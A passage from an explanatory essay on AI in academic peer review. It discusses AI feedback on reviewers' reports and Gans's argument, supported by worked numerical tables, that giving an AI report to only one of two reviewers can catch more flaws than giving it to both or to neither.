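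AI can also give feedback on the human review instead of the paper. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with about 20,000 reviews. Random assignment matters because reviewers who volunteer for feedback are probably more conscientious. Li reports that the feedback helped reviewers and suggests that journals consider offering it.

This is consistent with Li's preference for human expert review without the influence of AI, because a reviewer who gets feedback on a finished report has already formed an opinion of the paper. If the AI points out that a comment such as "the theory is weak" is too vague for the author to act on, the reviewer can explain what is weak about the theory, and the criticism is still the reviewer's own. Li also expects that an automatic message saying a review appears to be AI-generated would discourage most people from submitting unedited AI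 output.

Feedback of this kind improves the reviews a journal receives, but it doesn't help editors find reviewers, and it gives unpaid reviewers more work. A journal that is short of reviewers would gain more from better screening than from feedback, which would be more useful where reviewers write only two lines.

### Giving the AI report to one reviewer

A journal that uses both an AI report and human reviewers must decide whether to show the reviewers the report. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) argues that giving it to one of two reviewers can be better than giving it to both or neither. The report may help a reviewer investigate the manuscript, but if both reviewers see it, they may repeat its mistakes, look in the same places and miss the same things.

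For example, suppose a manuscript on school meals and attendance has one fatal flaw. There is a 50% chance that the AI report points towards it, for instance because it is in the statistics. Otherwise, the flaw is of a kind the AI report misses. Perhaps the schools changed how they recorded attendance, which only people who know those schools would realise. The AI report also contains false alarms, so the editor acts on a flaw only if a human reviewer confirms it.

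A reviewer without the report finds 40% of the flaws of each kind. A reviewer with the report finds 90% of the flaws it points to but only 10% of the others, because its comments take up so much of the reviewer's time. The average across the two kinds is 50%, so each reviewer finds more flaws with the report than without it. The table gives the chance that at least one of the two reviewers finds the flaw.

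| Who gets the AI report | Report points towards the flaw | Flaw in the blind spot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| One reviewer | 94% | 46% | 70% |
| Both reviewers | 99% | 19% | 59% |

Giving the report to both reviewers is the worst choice here, although it improves each of them individually. When the report directs reviewers towards the flaw, giving it to the second reviewer raises the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw by only five points, because the first has nearly always found it already. When the flaw is in the blind spot, the second copy lowers that chance by 27 points.

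The result depends on how much the report distracts reviewers. If reviewers who had the report still found more than about a third of the blind-spot flaws, giving it to both reviewers would be best. A journal therefore can't choose a policy just by asking whether AI makes individual reviewers better.

If both reviewers already secretly consult similar AI tools, the bottom row describes the journal, even if its editors don't know it. Gans argues that giving both reviewers an official report can then help if it replaces some of that private use, though giving it to only one may still work better. In the example, the journal's figure would rise from 59% to 70% if the other reviewer worked without AI. Gans says the policy should depend partly on reviewers' willingness to comply and the cost of monitoring them.

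Withholding the AI report until the reviews are in doesn't completely solve the problem, because reviewers who know that AI will check the statistics may skip them and concentrate on theory. This division of labour is sensible only if the AI checks statistics well, since nobody else may catch the errors it misses.

Gans also proposes a way for journals to compare policies without knowing how good the manuscripts are. Journals would randomly give the report to neither, one or both reviewers, and then compare how much the reviewers disagree.

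A numerical example shows why disagreement can be informative. Suppose reviewers score each paper, and the average squared error of a score is 4 without the report and 2 with it. Mistakes in the report, which every reviewer who has it repeats, account for 1.5 of that 2, and the reviewer's own mistakes account for the other 0.5. All errors except the repeated ones are independent.

| Who gets the AI report | Average squared gap between the two scores | Average squared error of the two scores' mean |
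|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 8 | 2 |
| One reviewer | 6 | 1.5 |
| Both reviewers | 1 | 1.75 |

When both reviewers have the report, they agree closely, but their mean score is less accurate than when only one of them has it. An editor who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore make the mistake of giving the report to both.

The journal can observe only the gaps, but it can work out the errors from them. The error without the report is half of the first gap, or 4. Subtracting that from the second gap gives the error with the report, which is 2. If two reviewers with the report made separate mistakes, their gap would be 4. Their actual gap is 1, and half the difference, 1.5, is the error they share. This calculation assumes reviewers without the report don't make the same mistakes as the AI, so it would fail if many of them secretly used a similar tool.
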